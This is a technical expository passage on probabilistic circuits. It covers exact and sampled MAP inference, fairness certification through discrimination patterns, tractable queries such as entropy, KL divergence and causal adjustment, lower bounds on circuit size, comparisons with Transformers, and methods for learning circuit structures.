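This drops below $\delta$ once $M$ reaches $\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\hat p}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, a best probability of one in a thousand requires about 4,600 samples, and one in a million requires about 4.6 million. The algorithm can also stop with an exact answer if the total probability of everything it hasn't drawn is at most $\hat p$.

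Proving that an assignment is the most likely one can be much harder than finding it. If all assignments are equally likely, the first sample is optimal, but proving this by sampling would take more work than listing every assignment. The sampling method is efficient only when the probability of the best assignment shrinks no faster than polynomially as the number of variables grows.

Shorvon and colleagues compared two versions of their method with five others on sum-product networks learned from 20 data sets. The better version also tries changing one variable at a time in its best candidates. The main method they compared it with was argmax-product, which Conaty and colleagues had introduced to improve on max-product. At each sum node, argmax-product takes each child's assignment, evaluates it on the whole sum, and keeps the best. This gives the right answer in the three-component example,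 because it compares the full 0.6 for b with 0.4 for a.

The table shows on how many of the 20 data sets each method had the best average rank, counting ties.

| Problem | Variables to find | Sampling with one-variable changes | Argmax-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 20% | 16 | 15 |
| MPE | 50% | 10 | 18 |
| Marginal MAP | 20% | 19 | 14 |
| Marginal MAP | 50% | 11 | 14 |

Sampling becomes harder as the number of unknowns grows. On the largest data sets, with 500 variables, finding half of them means searching about $1.8\times10^{75}$ assignments. When the sampler runs out of time, it can still provide a weaker certificate. On one difficult data set, the best certificate at a tolerance of 25 per cent had a 34 per cent chance of being wrong. Combining sampling with argmax-product may be more useful. Starting the sampler from argmax-product's answer led to a better assignment in 40 per cent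 of trials.

### Finding the worst case of discrimination

Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, studied a search that matters directly to an auditor. Let $d$ be a favourable decision, $x$ the values of one or more sensitive attributes, and $y$ any other facts about a person. The combination of $x$ and $y$ is a discrimination pattern if

$$|P(d\mid x,y)-P(d\mid y)|>\delta.$$

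This score is the change in someone's chance of a favourable decision when they disclose the sensitive attributes, whereas the hiring gap compared two groups. In the hiring circuit, learning that G=1 raises the probability of a hire from 0.56 to 0.704. The score is 0.144, which exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so this case counts as a discrimination pattern.

Checking one pattern takes at most four passes, but each additional yes-or-no feature roughly triples both the number of candidate patterns and the number of marginal queries.

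A model can look fair on average and still treat people very differently in particular contexts. Selvam and colleagues learned circuits from the COMPAS data on reoffending, before and after applying a standard procedure for removing bias. On the original data, the overall gap between groups was 0.183, and 3,866 patterns had scores above 0.05. After a nearly complete repair, the gap was only 0.019, but 659 such patterns remained, and the worst had a score of 0.225.

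Their exact algorithm builds patterns one feature at a time. To discard a branch, it needs an upper bound on the score of every pattern that extends the current one. Computing this bound requires the highest and lowest probability of a favourable decision over all ways of filling in the missing features. The probability given a partial description is an average over complete descriptions, so its highest and lowest values occur at complete descriptions. A program can find these values in at most quadratic time if the circuit is deterministic and structured-decomposable and the decision variable is at the top.

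Pruning helped only modestly. On COMPAS, with seven features, finding the worst pattern took 24.4 seconds, compared with 40.2 seconds for checking every candidate. On the Adult income data, with 13 features, the algorithm still had to explore about three quarters of the candidates. Pruning helped more when the ranking also took into account how many people a pattern affects, reducing the search on Adult by a factor of up to 24.

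Selvam and colleagues also tried a random search that adds one feature at a time, favours additions with high scores, and needs only a few passes per step. In ten minutes on Adult, it found 113,763 patterns with scores above 0.05, while the exact algorithm found 37,167. It also found a worse case of discrimination, with a score of 0.687 against 0.673. However, only the exact search can certify that a model has no discrimination patterns, and it must run to completion to do so. Thirteen features is few for a model of people's records, so certification looks out of reach for large circuits unless the bounds improve greatly.

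Thousands of patterns are also too many to read. One remedy is to report a single pattern in place of its extensions when all of them are also discriminatory. On a COMPAS model with 1,164 patterns at a threshold of 0.1, one such pattern, for unmarried people with a low-to-medium supervision level, represented 512 of them. Another remedy is to keep a pattern only if no other is both more discriminatory and more common, which left 28.

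### Averages that need more structure

Some averages are also hard to compute. Entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$, measures how uncertain a distribution is. One pass through an ordinary circuit can't compute entropy, because the logarithm of a weighted sum doesn't split into separate terms. In a deterministic circuit, at most one term of each sum is non-zero for any given $x$, so the logarithm can move inside the sum.

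In the deterministic hiring circuit, choosing between two equally weighted components contributes 1 bit of entropy. The decision inside contributes 0.88 bits for one component and 0.98 for the other, an average of 0.93, so the total is 1.93 bits.

In *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, Vergari, Choi and colleagues worked out conditions under which circuits can answer a query efficiently. They break the query into simple operations, such as taking a logarithm or multiplying two circuits, each of which outputs another circuit. Then they track which properties each operation preserves. If the final circuit is smooth and decomposable, one last summation gives the answer.

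The table combines their results with those for searching and causal adjustment. All circuits are smooth and decomposable, and $q$ is a second circuit over the same variables.

| Question | Formula | Structure that makes it tractable | Without that structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | $\max_x p(x,e)$ | Determinism | NP-hard |
| Marginal MAP | $\max_y\sum_z p(y,z,e)$ | Marginal determinism for the queried variables | NP-hard |
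| Entropy | $-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$ | Determinism | coNP-hard |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$ | Determinism in both circuits and a shared vtree | #P-hard |
| Squared difference | $\sum_x (p(x)-q(x))^2$ | Shared vtree | #P-hard |
| Product of two circuits | $p(x)\,q(x)$ | Shared vtree | #P-hard |
| Expected prediction of a model $f$ | $\sum_x p(x)f(x)$ | $f$ is a circuit with the same vtree, or a sum of decision trees | Hard even for logistic regression |
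| Causal (backdoor) adjustment | $\sum_z p(z)\,p(y\mid x,z)$ | Structured decomposability and marginal determinism for $x$ and $z$ together | #P-hard |

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, so an auditor could use it to see how much a model changed after retraining. Vergari and colleagues computed it exactly on circuits learned from standard data sets. It usually took a few seconds or less, and about 65 seconds in the slowest case, where an intermediate circuit had over 3 million edges. The squared difference also compares two models but doesn't need determinism. (Total variation distance adds up absolute differences, which don't split over sum nodes.)

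*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) extends this approach to queries that mix searching with averaging, including marginal MAP.

### Why products need a shared vtree

Multiplying two circuits is a step in several of these queries. Take the four variables G, H, A and R, and suppose that a product node in each circuit splits them into {G, H} and {A, R}. The product of the two nodes is

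$$p_1(G,H)\,p_2(A,R)\;q_1(G,H)\,q_2(A,R)=(p_1q_1)(G,H)\;(p_2q_2)(A,R).$$

One large multiplication has become two smaller ones over separate variables, and the program can repeat the step further down. At a pair of sum nodes, it multiplies every child of one by every child of the other. The resulting circuit's size is at most about the product of the two original sizes.

If the second circuit instead splits the variables into {G, A} and {H, R}, the product is $p_1(G,H)\,p_2(A,R)\,q_1(G,A)\,q_2(H,R)$. These factors link the four variables in a ring, so they can't be grouped into two factors with disjoint scopes. Vergari and colleagues proved that multiplying circuits that split their variables differently is #P-hard, even if both are deterministic and each follows its own vtree. A circuit without structured decomposability can't be squared efficiently in general, because its own product nodes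 may split the same variables in different ways.

One solution is to rebuild one of the circuits to follow the other's vtree. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method. The method first represents the circuit as a tree-shaped Bayesian network, in which a latent variable at each branching point of the vtree records which product node is in use. For each group of variables in the new vtree, it then finds latent variables that, once known, make the group independent of everything outside it. This independence lets the program build a separate piece of circuit for each combination of those latent variables' values.

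If each latent variable has up to $h$ values and the program must handle up to $m$ of them together, the new circuit for $n$ variables has size at most proportional to $nh^m$, compared with $nh^2$ for the original. With $h=100$, handling four latent variables together instead of two can make the circuit 10,000 times as large. In the worst case, $m$ grows with the number of variables and the circuit's size grows exponentially.

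Zhang and colleagues also identify a class of circuits that require much less computation, polynomial or slightly more. In these "contiguous" circuits, the variables have a fixed order and every group in the vtree is an unbroken stretch of that order. But nothing ensures that two circuits learned separately will use the same order, so anyone who expects to compare or combine them would do better to fix a common vtree at the start.

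### Averaging a second model's predictions

An auditor may have a circuit that models the population and a separate model that makes the decisions, such as a lender's credit-scoring model. The average score for a group is the expectation of the second model's output under the circuit's distribution. This average is hard to compute when the second model is a logistic regression.

Decision trees are much easier. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a list of conditions on single features, such as "income below 20,000 and at least two missed payments". The circuit can compute the probability of each list with one marginal query, so the average prediction is

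$$\sum_{\text{leaves}}(\text{prediction at the leaf})\times P(\text{conditions for the leaf}).$$

The same method works for a sum of many trees, and Vergari and colleagues show that it requires only a smooth and decomposable circuit. For 200 trees with 50 leaves each, the auditor needs at most 10,000 marginal queries. To get the average for a group, the auditor first conditions the circuit on membership in that group.

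This gives the average score, but the auditor may want the approval rate. If the lender approves everyone whose total score passes a threshold, that rate depends on all the trees together, so it can't be found by adding up the leaves separately.

### Causal adjustment

A circuit represents associations, but under suitable assumptions an analyst can use it to estimate a causal effect. Suppose an employer wants to know whether interview coaching helps applicants get hired. Better-educated applicants may be more likely both to take the coaching and to be hired anyway, so comparing hiring rates directly would be misleading. Backdoor adjustment compares coached and uncoached applicants with the same background, then averages over backgrounds:

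$$P(\text{hired if coached})=\sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{hired}\mid\text{coached},z).$$

Here $z$ stands for the background variables that could bias the comparison. For any single value of $z$, each term takes only a few passes. But the number of values grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the usual shortcut fails because each term includes a division by $P(\text{coached},z)$. A circuit computes this probability as a sum of many parts, and the reciprocal of a sum can't be broken into the reciprocals of its parts. Wang and Kwiatkowska proved that the calculation is #P-hard even on deterministic, structured-decomposable circuits. It becomes tractable if the circuit stays deterministic after every variable except the treatment and the background variables is summed out.

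They tested this on five known Bayesian networks, learning a circuit from 1,000 samples of each. They compared the circuits with a simple method that counts how often each outcome occurs for each observed combination of treatment and background.

| Network | Background variables | Error with the circuit | Error with counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4 | 0.269 | 0.014 |
| Sachs | 4 | 0.180 | 0.022 |
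| Child | 13 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Win95pts | 59 | 0.004 | 0.051 |
| Andes | 202 | 0.038 | 0.098 |

The circuit took under eight seconds even with 202 background variables. It was more accurate than counting on the three larger problems but far less accurate with four background variables. The calculation was exact in every case, so the errors came from the learned distribution. The formula identifies the causal effect only if $z$ covers every source of bias in the comparison. That assumption comes from the analyst's causal diagram, and no query to the circuit can confirm it.

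## What does the guarantee cost in size and expressive power?

An exact answer takes time in proportion to the circuit's size, and nothing so far has limited that size. Any distribution over yes-or-no variables can be represented by a smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuit with a single sum node and one product for each complete assignment of values, weighted by that assignment's probability. With 50 variables, that circuit has about $10^{15}$ products. The useful question is therefore how small a circuit of a given kind can be while still representing a given distribution, which is called expressive efficiency. "Small" usually means polynomial in the number of variables.

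Many distributions have small circuits. Suppose a program computes a function of $n$ variables by reading them once in a fixed order and keeping one of $k$ possible states in memory. Martens and Medabalimi (2014) show in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* that a circuit of size proportional to $nk^2$ can compute the same function. If the variables are yes/no answers, the program needs two states to check whether the number of yes answers is even, and about $n$ states to check whether most answers are yes.

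Some distributions can't have small circuits because their marginals are #P-hard to compute, and a small circuit would make them easy. These distributions would probably be hard to learn with any model. The more revealing cases are distributions whose marginals are easy to compute but that still need enormous circuits.

### A lower bound from start to finish

Let $x$ be a uniformly random string of $n$ bits and let $y$ be a copy of it. Their joint distribution $p(x,y)$ is $2^{-n}$ when the strings are equal and 0 otherwise.

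Suppose the vtree puts all of $x$ on one side of its root and all of $y$ on the other. Every product node over the full set of variables then multiplies a function of $x$ by a function of $y$. Above those nodes there are only weighted sums, so the whole circuit has the form

$$p(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\theta_k\,f_k(x)\,g_k(y),$$

where $N$ is the number of these product nodes.

The probabilities form a matrix with a row for each value of $x$ and a column for each value of $y$. The matrix of a single term $f_k(x)\,g_k(y)$ has rank at most 1, because all its rows are multiples of the same row. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so the right-hand side has rank at most $N$. The matrix on the left has $2^{-n}$ along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its $2^n$ rows are linearly independent, so its rank is $2^n$. Hence $N\ge 2^n$. For 50-bit strings, this is more than $10^{15}$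 products.

A better vtree avoids all this by pairing each $x_i$ with $y_i$:

$$p(x,y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac12[x_i=0][y_i=0]+\tfrac12[x_i=1][y_i=1]\right).$$

A square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Each pair uses four input nodes, two products and a sum, and another $n-1$ products join the pairs. For 50-bit strings, the circuit has 399 nodes.

### From one vtree to every circuit

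The first circuit was huge because of a bad vtree. A proof that a distribution is hard for every decomposable circuit must cover every way of splitting the variables.

The standard method takes the circuit apart one node at a time. Assuming each product node has two children, it starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with more variables until it reaches a node whose scope contains between a third and two thirds of the variables. Decomposability ensures that this node is never multiplied by anything that shares its variables, so the circuit's output is the node's value times some function of the remaining variables, plus a part that doesn't use the node. The method then deletes the node and repeats. Each round removes one node, so a circuit with $s$ nodes is a sum of at most $s$ "balanced" products.

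In a structured-decomposable circuit, all these products split the variables in the same way, and the rank argument applies as before. It only needs a function whose matrix has high rank for every balanced split. De Colnet and Mengel (2021), in *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits*, construct one from a network in which every point has three links. Each point has a yes-or-no variable, and the function starts at 1 and doubles for every link with at least one endpoint set to 1. If a split separates the ends of a link, that link's own matrix is

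$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2, and each further well-separated link that the split cuts doubles the rank. They choose a network so well connected that every balanced split cuts a number of such links proportional to $n$. Every structured-decomposable circuit for this function therefore has exponential size, even if it uses negative weights.

Without a shared vtree, each balanced product may split the variables differently, so a high rank for one split no longer rules out a sum with few terms. Martens and Medabalimi found a different argument for this case, along with an example whose marginals are easy to compute.

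### Spanning trees

A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the points of a network without forming a loop. The distribution is uniform over the spanning trees of a network of $m$ points in which every two points are linked. It has one variable for each link, which is 1 if the link is in the tree.

Its marginals are easy because a theorem of Kirchhoff's turns counting spanning trees into computing a determinant. The matrix has each point's number of links on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, minus the number of links between each two points. Deleting one row and the matching column, then taking the determinant, gives the number of trees. For a triangle this is

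$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=3.$$

Merging a link's two endpoints and counting again gives the number of trees that contain that link. The triangle becomes two points with two links between them, which has two spanning trees. The original triangle has three, so the link's marginal probability is 2/3. Deleting a link before counting gives the number of trees without it. With $n$ links, computing any marginal takes time proportional to at most about $n^{1.19}$.

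The lower bound starts from one balanced product $g\cdot h$ in an ordinary circuit, which has no negative weights. Since no other term can cancel it, this product must be zero for any set of links that isn't a spanning tree. We colour a link red if $g$ depends on it and blue if $h$ does, and take a triangle with two red links and one blue. If $g$ could be positive with both red links present, and $h$ could be positive with the blue link present, their product would be positive for some set containing the whole triangle, which is a loop and so can't be part of a tree. The product is therefore zero either for every tree with both red links or for every tree with the blue one.

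With at least 20 points, there are at least $m^3/60$ two-coloured triangles, and each imposes a restriction of this kind. Martens and Medabalimi show that at most a fraction $2^{-m/15120}$ of all spanning trees obeys every restriction. The terms must cover all the trees between them, so there are at least $2^{m/15120}$ terms. In their version of the decomposition, a circuit of size $s$ gives up to $s^2$ terms, so

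$$s\ge 2^{m/30240}.$$

This refuted a speculation by Poon and Domingos that sum-product networks could efficiently represent every distribution with tractable marginals. The constant is very weak, though. For a network of 302,400 points, which has about 46 billion link variables, the formula guarantees a minimum of only 1,024 nodes. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would improve the constant substantially. They also leave open whether distributions that people want to model in practice resemble this one.

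### What subtraction buys

Computing a determinant involves subtraction, which ordinary circuits can't do. But the one-pass derivation doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, so a smooth and decomposable circuit with negative weights still gives exact marginals. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that a single subtraction can make an arithmetic circuit exponentially smaller. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) proves that this holds even for a subtraction between two three-layer circuits. Negative weights also explain the power of probabilistic generating circuits, a model that covers both ordinary circuits and a family based on determinants. *Probabilistic Generating Circuits* (Agarwal and Bläser, 2024) shows how to convert any such model into a circuit with negative weights, with only a polynomial increase in size.

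Subtraction helps most when the data has gaps. A mixture with negative weights can model points scattered around a ring by subtracting a narrower bump from the middle of a broad one, while an ordinary mixture has to place many small bumps around the ring.

The difficulty is to learn negative weights without ever producing a negative probability. Loconte, Sladek and colleagues (2024), in *Subtractive Mixture Models via Squaring*, let a circuit $c$ have any real weights and use its square:

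$$p(x)=\frac{c(x)^2}{\sum_{x'}c(x')^2}.$$

Computing the denominator means multiplying the circuit $c$ by itself, so $c$ must be structured-decomposable. In exchange, small squared circuits can represent some distributions that need exponentially large ordinary circuits with the same kind of structure.

An ordinary circuit can also be exponentially smaller than a squared one. Wang and Van den Broeck (2024) show this in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* by reading the variables as the binary digits of a whole number and making the probability proportional to that number plus 1. An ordinary circuit can compute this with one term per digit. A squared circuit would have to compute a square root of that sum, and a matrix that contains the square roots of enough different primes has exponentially high rank, so the circuit must be exponentially large. Loconte,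 Mengel and Vergari (2025) independently proved a similar result in *Sum of Squares Circuits*. Both groups then proposed sums of squared circuits, which include ordinary structured circuits and single squared circuits as special cases.

A reader can't interpret a negative weight such as −0.3 as a share, the way 0.6 in the hiring circuit was the share of applicants who came from the first component. *How to approximate inference with subtractive mixture models* points out that these mixtures therefore lack the usual latent variables, so a program can't draw samples by picking a component at random.

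### Determinism, depth and sharing

Subtraction gives deterministic circuits no advantage, because no two terms in a sum are ever non-zero together, so none can cancel. De Colnet and Mengel show that making every negative constant positive leaves the circuit's output unchanged.

Determinism itself can make a circuit exponentially larger, because dividing overlapping components into separate cases can take exponentially many cases. De Colnet and Mengel prove this by turning each circuit into a logical one, replacing sums with OR, products with AND, and positive constants with "true". The logical circuit has the same graph and is true exactly where the original has a positive value. Size gaps that earlier researchers proved for logical circuits therefore also hold for the original circuits, without any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

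The table compares this effect with those of limiting a circuit's depth and of preventing node reuse. $n$ is the number of variables, and $c$ is a positive constant that differs between rows.

| Restriction | Size with the restriction, for some function | Size without it |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | At least $2^{c\sqrt n}$ | Polynomial |
| Three layers, counting the inputs | At least $2^{n/2}$ | Proportional to $n$, with four layers |
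| At most $d$ products on any path | At least $n^{c(\log n)^{1/2d}}$ | At most about $n^2$, with $d+1$ products |
| No node with more than one parent | At least $n^{c\log n}$ | At most about $n^{4/3}$ |

Delalleau and Bengio gave the first results on depth for sum-product networks in 2011. They found functions that a deep circuit can compute with size proportional to $n$, but for which a three-layer circuit needs about $2^{\sqrt n}$ nodes. Martens and Medabalimi used the two equal strings to obtain the stronger figure in the table. The rank argument applies directly because a three-layer circuit is a sum of products of input nodes, and each product factorises across every split of the variables.

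Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. A three-layer circuit for 50-bit strings still needs about 94 trillion products, even if it may give unequal strings a total probability of up to a quarter and the probabilities of equal pairs may differ by up to a factor of two.

Delalleau and Bengio compared only three-layer circuits with deeper ones. The third row of the table comes from Martens and Medabalimi, who proved that each further layer of products helps, whatever the depth. They also showed that any circuit of polynomial size has an equivalent of polynomial size with depth proportional to $(\log n)^2$, which limits how much depth is useful.

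The last row matters to anyone who wants to follow a circuit by eye. If every node has a single parent, each part has one role and a reader can study it in one place. But some circuits become much larger when written that way.

### Fast marginals without a small circuit

Spanning trees defeat ordinary decomposable circuits, but a broader kind of circuit might still cover every distribution with easy marginals. Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, tested this idea on a kind that includes all the known models with tractable marginals over yes-or-no variables. Every function $f$ of such variables has exactly one polynomial $p$ in which no variable has an exponent above 1. For this polynomial,

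$$\sum_x f(x)=2^n\,p\!\left(\tfrac12,\ldots,\tfrac12\right),$$

because averaging it over independent coin flips gives the same result as plugging in each coin's average. A small circuit for $p$ therefore gives marginals even if its internal product nodes aren't decomposable. Determinants qualify, although their known small circuits are not decomposable.

These circuits can also go beyond marginals and compute the probability that exactly $k$ of the variables are 1. An auditor might ask for the probability that an applicant has exactly three out of twenty risk flags. The program attaches a symbol $t$ to each variable's value of 1 and computes with polynomials in $t$ throughout the circuit. In one of Broadrick and colleagues' examples, with three variables and the first fixed at 0, the result is $0.05+0.16t+0.04t^2$. The coefficient of $t$, 0.16, is the probability that the first variable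 is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1.

Marginals of their counterexample are easy to compute, but counting its satisfying assignments by their number of 1s is #P-hard. The function equals 1 when every parity constraint in a list holds, and each constraint requires an odd number of 1s among a few variables. Fixing some of the variables leaves linear equations modulo 2. Gaussian elimination either finds a contradiction or reduces them to $r$ independent equations in $u$ free variables, which have $2^{u-r}$ solutions. Counting only the solutions with exactly $k$ ones is much harder, because fixing certain variables can turn on any chosen set of three-variable parity constraints, and counting the $k$-ones solutions of such sets is a known #P-complete problem.

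A small circuit would make this count easy. So if the hardest counting problems have no polynomial-time algorithm (FP ≠ #P), no efficient procedure can construct small circuits of any known kind for the function. Exact marginals therefore don't require a circuit, and there may be tractable models more compact than any researchers have found.

Broadrick and colleagues also identified a stronger kind of query for which circuits are, in one sense, all there is. Virtual evidence multiplies the probabilities of a variable's values by chosen factors, as when an unreliable report favours one value without settling it. In the hiring circuit, a report that favours G=1 by three to one gives a hiring probability of

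$$\frac{3\times0.352+1\times0.208}{3\times0.50+1\times0.50}=0.632.$$

Suppose an algorithm computes a function's marginals under any virtual evidence in polynomial time, on an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly and does each arithmetic operation in one step. Then the function has a small circuit of the broad kind. In the proof, the algorithm's additions, subtractions and multiplications already form a circuit, and a classical method removes the divisions. Comparisons may send different inputs down different branches, but at least one branch handles enough inputs to determine the whole polynomial, so the circuit from that branch is correct everywhere. Whether the result holds for real computers, which can also manipulate the individual bits of a number, remains an open question.

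### Circuits against Transformers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same notion of rank to compare circuits with Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*. If a function's variables are split into two groups, $A$ and $B$, its separation rank is the smallest number of products $g(A)\,h(B)$ that add up to it. For a structured-decomposable circuit with $T$ variables, they derived a maximum separation rank whose logarithm is about $T\log d$, where $d$ measures how many different functions each part of the circuit passes upwards. This is comparable to the figure for a Transformer.

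Their proof gives an upper bound, and the 399-node circuit for equal strings reaches it. The rank between $x$ and $y$ is $2^{50}$, because that split separates the two variables in every pair at the bottom of the vtree. Between variables that the vtree groups together and the rest, the rank is at most $d$. A circuit can therefore represent very rich dependence, but only where its vtree puts the related variables close together. In a Transformer, by contrast, the connections between positions depend on the input.

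Zhao and colleagues tested this on sequences of 32 tokens, half of them random and half copies. The copies came either immediately after the originals or 16 places later. They trained circuits with two vtrees, one for each pattern. The scores below are the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Neighbouring copies | Distant copies |
|---|---|---|
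| Circuit that pairs neighbours | 3.158 | 6.297 |
| Circuit that pairs distant positions | 6.283 | 3.144 |
| Transformer | 3.018 | 3.018 |

With the wrong vtree, the score was about twice as high, as we would expect from a model that had learned almost nothing about copying.

One remedy is to join circuits with different vtrees under a new sum node, which gives a circuit that is decomposable but no longer structured. On a mixture of the two copying patterns, this lowered the score from 6.219 for the best single circuit to 5.431. The gain was smaller on airline queries (from 6.975 to 6.779), and there was none on newspaper text. Zhao and colleagues prove that joining can save more than a polynomial amount of size if no single vtree suits both parts. The two copying patterns don't meet that condition, because one vtree could group two neighbouring positions with their two distant partners.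 This would keep the circuit polynomial in size, though it might need a component for every pair of tokens. The experiment therefore shows how much a fixed vtree worsens the score at a limited width, and doesn't test the theorem.

A second limitation is that a circuit can make sharp predictions for only a limited number of different tokens. Given the preceding text, it predicts the next token with a weighted average of $k$ fixed distributions. The average can give a token more than half the probability only if at least one of the $k$ distributions does, and each distribution can do this for only one token. So across all contexts, at most $k$ different tokens can get more than half the probability. A Transformer computes unrestricted scores and then converts them into probabilities. Even with two hidden dimensions, it could place every token's output vector at a different point on a circle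 and predict any of them almost with certainty.

To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues swapped the output layers. They gave a hidden Markov model, which is a simple circuit for sequences, a score-based output, and gave a small Transformer an output that averaged fixed distributions. Score-based outputs did better in both families, on single words, newspaper text and Wikipedia text. The modified Markov model roughly matched the two-layer Transformer on newspaper text, but still did worse on the larger Wikipedia set. It also has about twice as many parameters as the original Markov model, whereas the two Transformers are the same size, so comparing the Transformers better isolates the effect of the output layer. The modified Markov model's output is no longer a weighted average, so the one-pass guarantee doesn't cover it.

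### Size and reading

Nobody can read a circuit with $10^{15}$ products, so an exponential lower bound rules out reading for that kind of circuit. But a very large circuit doesn't necessarily mean that the distribution is complicated. For example, "the two strings are equal" is a short rule that takes an astronomically large graph to express with the wrong vtree.

A small circuit may be unreadable too. The 399-node circuit is easy to follow because each sum node concerns one pair of bits, but a limit on size doesn't require that structure. Overlapping components and shared nodes make a circuit smaller but harder to follow. A circuit of size $n^3$ also counts as small in the theory, though with 1,000 variables it has a billion edges.

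## How are circuits with millions of weights built, and how well do they fit?

The largest trained circuits now have close to a billion weights. Building a circuit means choosing a graph, usually called the structure, and then fitting the weights on its edges. A program can derive the structure from the data, or a researcher can fix it beforehand. People reading the circuit might learn something about the domain from a structure derived from data, but a structure fixed beforehand contains only what its designer put in.

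### Learning the structure

Gens and Domingos published the best-known method, LearnSPN, in 2013. It treats the data as a table with one row per example and one column per variable. It first tests whether the columns fall into groups that are statistically independent of each other. If they do, it creates a product node with one child per group. If not, it groups similar rows into clusters and creates a sum node with one child per cluster, weighted by the cluster's share of the rows. It repeats this on each smaller table until only single columns are left, and these become input nodes.

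In the hiring data, G and H are dependent, so the program would start by clustering the applicants. Suppose it put 600 of the 1,000 applicants in one cluster and 400 in the other, and G and H looked independent within each. The resulting circuit would have the same shape and root weights (0.6 and 0.4) as the original hiring circuit.

A reader could check a learned structure, since each product node records that certain variables looked independent among certain examples. But the recorded independences depend on the order of the cuts. Ju (2026) points out in *SymCircuit* that such methods never revisit a decision, so they can't recover from an early mistake.

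Ju instead trains a Transformer to write a circuit's structure one symbol at a time, and blocks any symbol that would break smoothness or decomposability. The Transformer first learns to imitate circuits built by LearnSPN, then improves through reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to structures that fit the data better. Ju has tried this on only two data sets, with 16 and 69 variables.

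### Fixing the structure in advance

The simplest fixed structure is random. A RAT-SPN, introduced by Peharz, Trapp and colleagues in 2018, splits the variables into two random halves, splits each half again, and so on. It puts a group of sum nodes at each branching point, repeats the construction with new random splits, and mixes the copies at the root. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2021) calculate in *HyperSPNs* that a RAT-SPN with 1,000 variables, groups of ten nodes and ten copies has about a million weights.

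Other layouts use what the designer knows about the type of data. For images, Poon and Domingos cut the picture into smaller and smaller rectangles. For text, a common choice is a hidden Markov model, a chain with one latent variable for each character or token. Each latent variable depends on the previous one and sets the probabilities for its own character or token. Every position uses the same weights.

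Fixed layouts became popular largely because they run fast. Graphics processors are good at multiplying large arrays and bad at following irregular graphs. Peharz and colleagues therefore organised their Einsum networks into "tensorized" layers, which handle nodes in blocks. Suppose a product splits some variables into two groups, and each group has a block of $K$ nodes with values $N_i$ and $N'_j$. The program forms all $K^2$ products of one value from each block, and each of the $K$ sum nodes above takes its own weighted average of them:

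$$S_k=\sum_{i,j}W_{kij}\,N_i\,N'_j.$$

With $K=40$, this block has 64,000 weights. One array operation computes every such block in a layer. This was 10 to 100 times faster than earlier software on large models. The test circuits had up to 9.4 million weights.

In a tensorized circuit, every sum node in a block connects to every product below it. The wiring is therefore the same throughout, and the weights contain everything the circuit has learned.

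### Hidden Chow-Liu trees

Hidden Chow-Liu trees, which date from 2021, take a little structure from the data and fix the rest. The construction has three steps:

1. For every pair of variables, compute the mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about the other. Keep the tree of links with the largest total.
2. Replace each variable $X_j$ in the tree with a latent variable $Z_j$ that has $h$ possible states.
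3. Attach $X_j$ to $Z_j$, so that the latent state sets the probabilities for the observed value.

If $r$ is the root and $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ is the parent of $j$ in the tree, the distribution is

$$p(x)=\sum_{z}p(z_r)\prod_{j\neq r}p(z_j\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})\prod_j p(x_j\mid z_j).$$

The sum covers $h^d$ combinations of latent states for $d$ variables. But the links form a tree, so a program can sum out the latent variables one at a time, starting from the leaves. Each link takes one multiplication by an $h\times h$ matrix, and these multiplications make up a smooth and decomposable circuit. With 200 variables and 1,000 latent states for each, the circuit has about 200 million transition weights.

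The tree shows readers which pairs of variables have strong links, but its 199 links are a very small part of a model with 200 million weights.

### Random structures against learned ones

Fit is usually measured by the average log-likelihood on test data, where a record's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Test records aren't used in training. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and scores closer to zero are better. The table compares structures on two standard data sets of yes-or-no variables, NLTCS, a survey, and Plants, which records which plants occur together. A model that treated every variable as a fair coin flip would score −11.09 on NLTCS and −47.83 on Plants.

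| Structure | NLTCS (16 variables) | Plants (69 variables) |
|---|---|---|
| LearnSPN | −6.093 | −12.98 |
| Random (RAT-SPN) | −6.011 | −13.44 |
| Random, with weights from a small neural network (HyperSPN) | −6.01 | −13.27 |
| Written by Ju's Transformer | −6.105 | −15.77 (training unfinished) |

The random structure did slightly better than LearnSPN on NLTCS and slightly worse on Plants, where LearnSPN gave a typical record about 1.6 times the probability that the random structure did. The scores come from different papers with different settings, so small gaps don't mean much. How a program fits the weights can matter far more than the structure. On the Ad data set, two implementations of the same random structures scored −48.5 and −26.3.

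A circuit with random splits models the plant data nearly as well as one whose splits were derived from it. When a random split separates related variables, the sum nodes above it can restore the dependence by mixing enough components. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a circuit's product nodes reflect real divisions in the domain.

Ju's results also suggest this. Differences among ten structures drawn from the trained Transformer accounted for 85 per cent of the estimated uncertainty in the predictions. This probably overstates how uncertain the structure is given the data, because the Transformer's distribution over structures is wider than the one Bayes' rule would give.

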